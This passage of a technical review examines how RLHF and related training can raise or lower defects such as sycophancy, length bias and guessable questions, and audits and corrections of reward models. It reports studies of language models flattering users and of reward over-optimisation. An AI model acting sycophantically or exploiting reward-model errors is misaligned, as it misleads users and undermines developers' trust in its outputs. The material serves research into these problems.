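where $p$ is the defect's current rate, $\bar r_1$ is the average score of outputs with the defect, and $\bar r_0$ is the average score of outputs without it. At the start of training, then, the defect becomes rarer only if outputs that have it score lower on average than other outputs for the same prompt. (Over many prompts, what counts is the average of the covariances.)

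The speed of the change depends on the factor $p(1-p)$, which peaks at 0.25 when half the outputs have the defect and is close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do. If a model writes only guessable questions, no reward can shift it towards unguessable ones, because it writes none that could be rewarded.

Rewarding a model for something other than the defect will still raise or lower the defect's rate if the two are correlated.

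### Guessable questions as a worked example

The table below gives invented proportions for four types of questions a model might ask about a text. For simplicity, answerability and guessability are yes-or-no properties, and $\eta = 1$. The last three columns show the mix after training on each of three rewards, rounded to whole percentages.

| Type of question | Start | Reward answerability | Reward answerability minus guessability | Penalise guessability |
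|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, not guessable | 30% | 37% | 56% | 44% |
| Answerable and guessable | 40% | 49% | 28% | 22% |
| Neither | 20% | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Guessable only | 10% | 5% | 3% | 5% |
| **All guessable** | 50% | 54% | 30% | 27% |
| **All answerable** | 70% | 86% | 84% | 65% |

If the reward is for answerability alone, each answerable question scores 1, which multiplies its probability by $e$, or about 2.72, while the others keep their weight. The four types then have weights of 0.82, 1.09, 0.20 and 0.10, which add up to 2.20. The two guessable types make up 1.19 of that, or 54%.

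Guessable questions became more common even though the reward does not depend on guessability. At the start, 80% of guessable questions were answerable, compared with 60% of the rest. Multiplying this gap of 0.2 by $p(1-p) = 0.25$ gives a covariance of +0.05 between guessability and answerability. Because the covariance is positive, rewarding answerability had to increase the share of guessable questions. A larger $\eta$ increases that share slightly more. As $\eta$ grows without limit, the share of answerable questions approaches 100% and the share of guessable questions approaches 57%.

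Subtracting guessability from the reward changes the covariance to −0.20, and the guessable share drops to 30% while answerability still improves. Penalising guessability alone lowers the guessable share slightly further but also makes fewer questions answerable, because answerable questions in this model's output tend to be guessable too. A developer who tracked only guessability would choose this last reward, which is the worst of the three for answerability.

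The combined reward does well here partly because 30% of the questions were already good. If 1% were good and 69% were answerable but guessable, the same reward would cut the guessable share only from 79% to 76%.

In Säuberli and Clematide's 2024 study, quality ratings had no clear relation to guessability, which suggests that the covariance is near zero and that raising the ratings would leave the defect roughly unchanged. But the study compared questions from three writers, and the condition concerns one model's questions about one text, where the relation could be different.

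### Why the direction can reverse

The covariance depends on the model's current outputs, which change during training, so its sign can change too. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few very high scores cause this. Suppose half of a model's outputs have a defect. Outputs without it all score 1. Outputs with it score 0, except that one in a hundred scores 5. Defective outputs score 0.05 on average, so weak optimization reduces the defect, and at $\eta = 0.5$ its rate falls from 50% to 40%. At $\eta = 2$, however, the rate rises to 97%, because the exponential multiplies the weight of the rare high-scoring outputs by about 22,000 and they become most of the model's outputs.

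Average scores therefore predict the result of light optimization, but under heavy optimization the highest scores matter most. A few badly misjudged outputs can then undo the effect of a reward that is right on average.

### From labellers' choices to sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues developed this theory to explain *sycophancy*, which is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy often gets worse after training on human preferences. The theory considers prompts that reveal a user's false belief. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. A response has the defect if it agrees with the false belief.

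The covariance condition implies that light training makes agreement more common if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. To relate these scores to labellers' choices, Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and choices that fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Under these assumptions, the gap in average score equals the average log-odds with which labellers choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Someone worried about guessable questions could check this directly by showing labellers pairs in which only one question is guessable and seeing which they choose.

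Counting wins in such pairs isn't quite enough to predict whether training will make agreement more common. Suppose four in five agreeing answers each beat a correction 80% of the time, and the rest are so bad that they win only once in a thousand comparisons. Agreement wins 64% of the comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is −0.27, so training at first makes agreement rarer. If the labellers' choices don't fit the formula, even the average log-odds can have the wrong sign, although the sign is reliable when the tilt is large compared with the reward model's error.

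According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), a consistent bias in labellers' choices can pass into the reward model and change the relative odds of different outputs. Nobody has yet measured how large this effect is in real RLHF systems.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using trivia and other factual questions that included a user's belief or challenge. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them all with three public reward models. The answers generated to support the user had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar across the three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

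By this estimate, training would push the wrong way on many prompts, though it would push the right way on most. The estimate is rough. The two instructions may have changed the answers' tone as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. One of their sample prompts asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not really a misconception.

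The second test is more convincing because it measures what happens when answers are selected for high reward. It used *best-of-n sampling*, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the highest scorer. This changes no weights, but like training it favours whatever scores well, and a similar covariance result holds for it. The answers came from a different language model, this time without instructions to agree or correct. As $n$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher in the first test and fell on the others. The same language model was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before, but that comparison pools all prompts, so it doesn't test the prediction about direction.

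### The smallest penalty that stops the damage

If a reward makes a defect more common, one can subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from every output that has it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps the defect from rising above its starting rate:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\eta} \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\eta r}$ over the starting model's outputs with the defect, and $m_0$ is the average over those without it. They prove that the resulting model is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, among all models no more sycophantic than the starting one.

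In the worked example, the reward for answerability gives $m_1 = 2.37$ and $m_0 = 2.03$, so $\lambda$ is about 0.16. This penalty holds the guessable share at 50%, and answerability still reaches 86%. But the minimal penalty only prevents an increase, so it is too small when the defect exists before training, as it does here in half the questions. Raising the penalty to 1 gives the combined reward from the table, which cuts the guessable share to 30% and lowers answerability by only two more percentage points.

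Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their correction, but they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. Such a penalty needs a detector for the defect, and a model trained with it will also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Agreement can be implicit or conveyed through framing, which makes it hard to detect.

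### When correcting one bias moves another

In the worked example, penalising guessability lowered answerability by five points, because the model's guessable questions were more often answerable. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how correcting one bias in a reward, such as a preference for long answers, can similarly make another bias worse.

In their simplest model, the reward adds $a$ points per unit of length, and length and confidence have correlation $\rho$ in the starting model's outputs, with each measured in standard deviations. Removing the length term changes the trained model's average confidence by

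$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\rho\, a}{\beta}$$

This is the covariance condition applied to the change in the reward. If longer answers tend to hedge more, $\rho$ is negative, and removing the reward for length makes the model more confident. With $\rho = -0.5$ and $a = \beta = 1$, confidence rises by half a standard deviation.

Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving from one feature to another. The formula is less dramatic, since the shift is the same size whether or not the reward favours confidence at all. It can also be a welcome shift, if $\rho$ is positive and the model was overconfident. Their classification of outcomes nevertheless counts any movement in another unwanted feature:

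| True quality after the correction | Other unwanted features stay put | Another unwanted feature moves |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Substitution |

They then tested a length correction in real training, using GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a public reward model. The penalty was 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each setting. As the penalty rose, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, which has free-form trivia questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether it was right. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed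 where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the changes.

The damage is clear, but its cause is less certain. Confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and a model pushed to write less may lose useful content. The researchers also set the penalty by hand instead of matching it to the reward model's measured length bias, so it may have been too strong.

In 14,375 responses to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault, the sycophantic responses, which endorsed the user's behaviour, were about 125 characters shorter, after controlling for model and prompt. This suggests that a length penalty would increase sycophancy. In the GRPO experiment, however, the penalty made no statistically significant difference to how often the model gave in to pushback. The two measures capture different kinds of sycophancy, so the result doesn't clearly contradict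 the theory, but it does show that a correlation in one set of outputs is an unreliable basis for predicting behaviour in another.

### Checking a correction on the wrong outputs

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of outputs. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test cannot establish that the correction works. They compare four cases that have the same reward, correction and test collection, and differ only in the language model to be trained. Any score computed on the test collection is the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true quality of each output. But training produces a success in one case, and a contaminated success, a substitution and an overcorrection in the others.

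Under the covariance condition, the effect of training depends on correlations among the model's own outputs, which may be very different from those in a fixed collection of answers. If length and hedging are correlated in the collection but not in the model's outputs, the collection will wrongly predict the effect of training.

Their re-test of a published length correction shows the problem. When all prompts in a set of general requests were pooled, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But training and best-of-n compare answers to the *same* prompt. Within prompts, four of the five corrected reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this correlation was larger in size than the original one. With one reward model, best-of-n accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points.

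Lamparth and colleagues also prove that one can distinguish the outcomes by comparing the outputs of models trained with and without the correction, provided one measures true quality and every other unwanted feature of interest. They surveyed 30 published works on bias correction, and none reported all of these measurements. Twelve found that quality improved in the optimised outputs but did not report enough about side effects. True quality is the hardest of these to measure, since a developer who could measure it directly would have little need for a proxy reward.

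### Over-optimisation and Goodhart's law

Even an unbiased reward can fail if training optimizes it too strongly. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provided the classic measurements, using models from the GPT-3 generation.

Gao and colleagues used a simulation because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. They took a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they used 90,000 of them to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

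The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method, the proxy's size and its training data. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the best-of-n curve peaks at $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 outputs, and all the improvement is gone by $d = 4$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 outputs, and it then predicted the results for 60,000.

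The covariance condition gives a simple explanation of the peak if $g$ stands for true quality instead of the defect. Quality rises while its covariance with the proxy among current outputs is positive, and falls once that covariance turns negative. If $g$ is the proxy itself, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. A rising proxy score is therefore guaranteed in the ideal case and gives a developer no information about quality.

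Several mechanisms can weaken the link between the proxy and the true score. The mildest is random error. If the proxy is the true score plus independent noise of equal variance, and both are normally distributed, only half of any gain in the proxy is real, but more optimisation still helps. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in the true score mainly to outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data. A reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, then apply this to absurdly long ones. Length can also accompany quality without causing it, since informative answers tend to be longer but padding an answer doesn't make it informative.

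Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The KL penalty kept the model from drifting as far but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, so it worked much like ending training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

The simulation does not model the problem in the reading-comprehension study, where the ratings missed the defect. The same gold model supplied the labels and scored the result, so the curves show only how badly a proxy learns the labels.

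### What later work changed

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap in the 2022 results, which had no clean rule for the amount of data. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that developers allow. They derive this from a simplified model and then test how the gain depends on $M$, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained about 95–99% of the variation in peak gold reward.

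Extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. The rule also implies that the permitted drift should grow with $\log M$. Allowing less drift wastes some of the information in the labels, while allowing more risks over-optimisation. For the smallest proxies, $\log M$ fits the gain almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its slow growth.

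According to Aouad and colleagues, researchers found in 2024 that methods like DPO produce the same rise and fall seen in 2022, so doing without a separate reward model doesn't remove the problem. Combining several reward models, or penalizing outputs whose scores are uncertain, can reduce it.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) identifies a case that the KL penalty does not solve, in which the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Raising an output's probability from one in a billion to 1% can add only about 0.15 to the KL divergence. If the reward model mistakenly gives that output a score of 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10, even if true quality does not.

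### Where real training departs from the formulas

The exact solution covers every possible output, however rare, but training uses only sampled outputs. If 1% of a model's questions are good, a group of eight contains at least one good question only about 8% of the time. The other groups have no good question to reinforce, so progress may be much slower than the formula suggests. Rare high-scoring outputs can also take longer to become dominant, because training can't reward an output that is never sampled.

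The formulas also treat each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Training it to agree less on medical questions may change how it answers political ones. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that finite data, limited model capacity and inexact optimisation could alter their predictions. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model, which is closer to the theory than to what developers do. They did not test human preferences or train the language model itself.

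The size of a penalty can also have a different effect in GRPO than in the exact solution. In the exact solution, doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $\eta$, so a penalty of 0.01 does almost nothing at ordinary settings. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. If a group's outputs differ only in whether they have the defect, a penalty of 0.01 produces the same advantages as a penalty of 1. If they also differ widely in other ways, the small penalty barely changes the advantages. A penalty chosen from the exact solution could therefore produce a much stronger or weaker correction in GRPO than the developer intended.

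## Audits of preference data and reward models

Whether training reduces a defect depends largely on how the reward scores outputs with that defect. Developers can check this before they train a language model, by examining the labellers' choices or the reward model fitted to them. Researchers do this in three main ways: they relate choices to measured features of the outputs, compare outputs that differ in only one feature, or look for the feature in the reward model's internal activity. Most of these audits concern length, formatting and sycophancy.

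### What predicts a choice

The oldest design is a regression. Researchers give every output a number for each feature, such as its word count or whether it agrees with the user, and fit

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \beta_k\,(f_{k,1} - f_{k,2})\Big)$$

where $f_{k,1}$ and $f_{k,2}$ are the two outputs' values for feature $k$, and $\beta_k$ is that feature's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score written as a weighted sum of named features, so the regression is a reward model that a person can read. A weight of 0.3 on agreement means that if two answers are alike in every other listed feature, the one that agrees with the user wins about 57% of the time.

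Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) applied this design to sycophancy in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, and that optimising against a preference model can trade truthfulness for agreement.

A regression describes the data that a reward model will learn from, but it can't establish that labellers chose an answer *because* it agreed with the user. Users are often right, so answers that agree with them are often correct, and if nobody has measured correctness, the weight on agreement will include its effect. A regression also can't give a weight to a feature that nobody recorded, such as guessability in ordinary quality ratings.

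Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork collection, which developers have used to train many leading open reward models. Labellers chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. Simple counts like these can't show whether labellers preferred the list formatting itself or chose those answers because they tended to be better organised.

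An accurate description of the data isn't enough to predict what a reward model will learn from it. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports on an ordinary reward model trained on the same collection, in which preferred answers were on average 84 tokens shorter than rejected ones. On a separate benchmark, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with answer length. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, if the benchmark's longer answers were also better, but a developer who knew the training average would have expected the model to favor shorter answers.

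### Pairs that differ in one feature

Researchers can test whether a feature affects an answer's score by rewriting the answer so that only that feature changes, then scoring it again. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with 100 questions for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which they define as making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. In one jargon example, they changed a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis".

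When a model rewrites an answer to change one feature, it also tends to make changes that nobody requested. The researchers therefore had a model rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that both versions would contain the kinds of unrequested changes the model tends to make.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice served as the standard. Bharadwaj and colleagues report *skew*, which is how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature, and *miscalibration*, which is how often the model disagrees with the human majority. A model can have the same skew as people and still disagree with them on individual pairs. For example, people and a model might each prefer the flattering version in half of the pairs, but not in the same pairs.

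Four reward models trained on the Skywork data disagreed with people on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. Choosing at random would give 50% disagreement, and the models did worse than that on jargon and vagueness.

The reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time, but people liked the lists about as much, so miscalibration was only about 13%. A strong preference for a feature is therefore not an error in itself, since people may share it.

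On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with them on 40.6% of pairs. The judge models in the study (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for people. Replacing human labellers with one of these judges would probably have made the preference signal more sycophantic.

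Across the pairs, having more of a feature had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so people slightly disfavored the features that the model rewarded. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences, which understates the result because it leaves out the opposite signs.

Unlike a regression, this design supports a causal claim about the rewrite. It provides weaker evidence about ordinary answers, where the feature is usually weaker and mixed with others. People liked jargon less in the rewritten pairs than in the training data, perhaps because isolating it made it easier to notice. All the questions were in English and had no earlier conversation, though sycophancy often builds up over several turns.

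### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took comparisons from the Skywork data in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer only. In each new comparison, an answer with the feature therefore lost to one without it. They fine-tuned the reward models on these comparisons, mixed with some ordinary ones to keep the data varied.

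Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The improvement was very uneven:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
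| List formatting | +4.7 |

With 100 pairs per feature, the three smaller changes could be chance. But there is good reason to expect the increases, because before retraining the reward models already matched people's preference for lists and had a weaker preference for flattery than people did. The new comparisons lowered both preferences, moving them away from people's.

Whether that counts as harm depends on what developers want. Retraining made the reward model slightly worse on sycophancy if it is meant to predict what people like. But if developers want an assistant that doesn't flatter, people's choices are the wrong standard, since people chose the flattering version about half the time. Miscalibration measures how far the reward model departs from human preferences, so it can't detect a fault that appears in both.

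The two answers in a test pair say roughly the same thing, but the new training comparisons also differ in content, because the losing answer had already lost to the winner before GPT-4o added the feature. The reward model can therefore get the comparison right by judging content, and it may learn less about the feature than it would from two versions of the same answer. The researchers did not train a language model against the corrected reward models, so the experiment shows a better signal on three features but does not show the effect on outputs.

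### Looking inside the reward model

A reward model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, and computes a score from them. If a feature such as length corresponds to one direction in the space of hidden states, researchers can find that direction and delete it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried this in *One Bias After Another* on five public reward models. One was from 2023 and built on a small model called DeBERTa, and the other four were newer and included the leader on the RewardBench2 benchmark.

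To find a direction, they collect hidden states for answers with the feature and answers without it, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. Call this vector $p$. For any answer with hidden state $h$, they then compute

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The product $p \cdot h$ measures how far the answer lies along the direction, and with $\alpha = 1$ the formula removes that component completely. If the final layer is linear, so that the score is $w \cdot h$ plus a constant, the new score is

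$$r_{\text{new}} = r - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,(p \cdot w)$$

The correction is the amount of the feature in the answer multiplied by the weight the final layer gives it. It needs no retraining and only a few hundred examples. The correction shows how much the score depends on the direction, but not whether the direction represents only the intended feature.

Fein and colleagues tested the effect of answer length using school mathematics problems, where a correct answer can be short or long. They measured how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one, both when the correct answer had about 170 words and when it had about 480. The incorrect answers were about as long as the short correct ones.

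| Reward model | Short correct answer | Long correct answer | Long correct answer, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The old model had the familiar bias toward long answers, which accounted for its 83.7% score. When lengths were similar, it couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Removing the direction eliminated the bias but left the model no better than chance. The newer models had the reverse bias and often ranked a correct answer below a wrong one because the correct answer was wordier. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers and had apparently overcorrected.

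The pooled correlation is misleading here too. On RewardBench2, the AllenAI model's scores correlated with length at +0.37, although the model scored long answers lower in the controlled pairs. Removing the direction raised the correlation to +0.44. From the correlation alone, one would wrongly conclude that the model favoured long answers and that the correction had made the problem worse.

Fein and colleagues therefore also looked at choices among 64 answers to the same prompt. The correction reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04 on general requests and from 0.076 to 0.007 on mathematics problems. The accuracy of the selected mathematics answers rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, a loss the researchers call acceptable because it is within 5 points. That margin is generous, since the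 top five models on the benchmark are only about 5 points apart.

Removing the direction worked most clearly for hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and the removal brought that loss close to zero. On MMLU, the Skywork Llama model originally scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged one almost every time. After the removal, it did so 65% of the time on questions it had ranked correctly and 34% of the time on those it had ranked incorrectly. The removal evidently exposed some information about the model's own uncertainty that a general penalty on hedging had hidden, rather than simply making the models favor hedged answers.

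The right amount of removal varies between reward models, so a developer would have to test the setting on each one. In a related test with labels of low, medium and high confidence, fully removing the directions raised the correlation between one Skywork model's preferred label and its accuracy from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another Skywork model.

### Agreement with the user

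The method did much worse on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues had the user suggest an answer in a sentence added to each question. They then measured how often a reward model accepted a wrong suggestion on questions it otherwise got right, and how often it accepted a correct suggestion on questions it otherwise got wrong. A good correction would lower the first rate without changing the second. The results for the AllenAI model were as follows.

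| Test | Gives way to a wrong suggestion | Accepts a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |
| GSM8K-MC (school mathematics) | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| PlausibleQA (factual questions) | 26.5% → 23.2% | 70.1% → 27.5% |
| BigBench (mixed reasoning) | 55.4% → 52.4% | 78.0% → 19.6% |

On MMLU, the model gave way to wrong suggestions 14 points less often, as the first column shows, but it also accepted correct ones 45 points less often. On the mathematics test, it gave way to wrong suggestions more often and accepted correct ones far less often. The mathematics result looks more like damage to the model's mathematical judgement than a weaker tendency to agree.

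The AllenAI model was the worst case, but the others had the same problem. Across five reward models and four tests, acceptance of wrong suggestions fell in 17 of 20 cases, and acceptance of correct ones fell in 18. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement is entangled with useful signals in the reward model's hidden states. This makes sense because the direction they built separates answers that match the user's suggestion from answers that don't, and matching is good when the suggestion is right.

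All five reward models had another bias that no single direction could remove. Their scores varied somewhat with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Few developers would think to list this feature, so a regression or a set of rewritten pairs would probably miss it.

### Weights that developers can read and change

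*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy by separating deserved agreement from giving in to the user. A judge compares the model's answer with a new answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The model's answer counts as sycophantic if the opinion moved its verdict towards what the user wanted to hear, so praising a poem equally warmly in both cases doesn't count.

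This was one of 329 rubric items that the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 derive from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They used the 89 items that varied enough in their experiments or that they needed for steering. Three open models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) each scored candidate answers on every item. Each model also ranked the answers by how well they fitted the constitution, whose full text was in the prompt.

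The researchers then repeated the regression design with many more features, fitting a reward $r = \sum_k \beta_k \phi_k$, where $\phi_k$ is an answer's score on item $k$. To fit rankings instead of pairs, they used the Plackett–Luce model, an extension of Bradley–Terry. It gives each candidate a probability of coming first proportional to $e^r$, removes the winner, and repeats this with the rest.

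The reward that best explained Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though Gemma was given a text that explicitly discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Giving a judge model written principles therefore doesn't guarantee that its preferences will follow them, which matters for any method that relies on both. However, the 89 items in the regression overlap, so some of the sycophancy weight could belong to another quality that Gemma preferred.

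The developers can see and change this incentive, which would be hidden among billions of weights in an ordinary reward model. Gaebler and colleagues tried two ways to change it.

The first is a *sign constraint*, which requires the fitted reward to give every desirable behaviour a weight of zero or more and every undesirable behaviour a weight of zero or less. Two items about political arguments were exempt. The rankings still determined how much each item mattered, but could no longer give an undesirable behaviour a positive weight. If the data favour a positive weight on sycophancy, the fit will normally set it to zero. The reward then no longer favours sycophancy directly, but doesn't penalise it either, and the weights on correlated items, such as warmth, can still rise to make up some of the difference.

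The second is an explicit penalty:

$$r' = r - b\,s\,(\phi_{\text{sycophancy}} + \phi_{\text{independence}})$$

Here $b$ sets the strength and $s$ is the standard deviation of the original reward. The second item in the brackets is "performative independence", which means shifting an answer away from the user's view for show. Without this item, a model could lower its sycophancy score by contradicting people.

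To test the penalty, the researchers used a task from Sharma and colleagues in which a user asks for feedback on a piece of writing and says they like or dislike it. They fine-tuned the model on the highest-reward candidate answer to each prompt. They then measured the average difference, on a five-point scale, between the model's ratings of the same text under the two framings. A stronger penalty reduced this gap substantially in all three models. The models were trained on poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also shrank on arguments. Some sensitivity to the user's opinion remained, partly because the grading was imprecise.

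Gaebler and colleagues describe the results with the sign-constrained reward as qualitatively similar, but in that experiment too, the sycophancy gap shrank as they increased the penalty. The evidence therefore supports the penalty more strongly than the constraint. The experiments also used one training run per setting and selected from a fixed set of answers, whereas reinforcement learning would search much harder for answers that score highly without being good.

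In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted preferences about job recommendations so that they increasingly favoured gender stereotypes. Conventional reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the language models, where it spread to film recommendations as well. The rubric reward, which is built from named items, passed on very little of it. One item measures whether a person's gender changed the recommendation, but none measures which gender benefited, so the reward could not directly favour stereotypes.

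That protection cuts both ways, because a reward that can't represent a defect can't easily penalise it either.

### Making the score ignore a feature

Other corrections act while the reward model is learning. Developers name a feature, and training then penalises any relation between it and the score.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, call a reward *counterfactually invariant* to length if an answer would have received the same score had it been longer or shorter but otherwise the same. Checking this directly would require pairs of answers rewritten to differ only in length, so they instead require the score to be statistically independent of length, a weaker condition that follows from their causal assumptions. They sort answers into bins by length, measure how much the distribution of the model's outputs differs between bins, and add that difference to the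 training loss. In a *conditional* version, they do this separately for preferred and rejected answers.

The sycophancy test added "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred answer in 80% of comparisons and to the start of the rejected answer in the other 20%. After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model produced the phrase in all 50 sampled answers on 92.67% of test prompts. The basic correction lowered this to 62.64%, and the conditional version to 19.78%.

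The experiment tests whether a reward model can ignore a fixed string of words. In the prompt template, the user's suggested answer is correct, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The reduction is large, but it isn't evidence about natural sycophancy, which is much harder for a reward model to ignore.

For film reviews, the researchers had skewed the training data so that a topic such as music went with positive reviews. Compared with an ordinary reward model, the conditional correction reduced the resulting bias from 13.5 to 2.9 on their scale, but it lowered accuracy on reviews that mentioned music from 74% to 56%. The basic correction raised that accuracy to 88% but left more of the bias, at 9.5. On restaurant reviews, both corrections improved accuracy.

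Li and colleagues replace independence with *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. It is zero only when the two are independent, and unlike an ordinary correlation it also registers relations that don't follow a straight line. Their ideal objective is

$$\max\; I(\text{preference};\, x, y_1, y_2) \;-\; \lambda\, I(\text{preference};\, b)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers to prompt $x$, $b$ is the unwanted feature, such as which answer is longer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Nobody can compute these terms exactly for a large model. In practice, a small second network tries to predict $b$ from the reward model's hidden states, and training changes the reward model so that the prediction fails.

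The method removed almost all of a formatting bias that Li and colleagues planted in the training data. They added comparisons in which an answer in bold, or one laid out as a list, beat an otherwise identical plain answer. These comparisons made up only about 2% of the data, but an ordinary reward model trained on it preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. The method reduced both figures to about 51–52%. Evidently, a small amount of consistently biased data can strongly bias a reward model when nothing else in the data contradicts it.

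It was much less effective against natural length bias. The correlation between score and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468, though that was the lowest of the methods compared. PPO training against the corrected reward produced shorter answers than the starting model's, averaging 679 tokens instead of 754, and the average score on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 66.2. About three-quarters of that net gain came from one benchmark, TriviaQA. The score on RACE, a reading-comprehension test, fell from 66.5 to 62.0.

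### When the feature is wanted

The same objection applies to all these corrections, and Li and colleagues acknowledge it for length. The more informative answer is often the longer one, so some of the relation between length and reward should remain.

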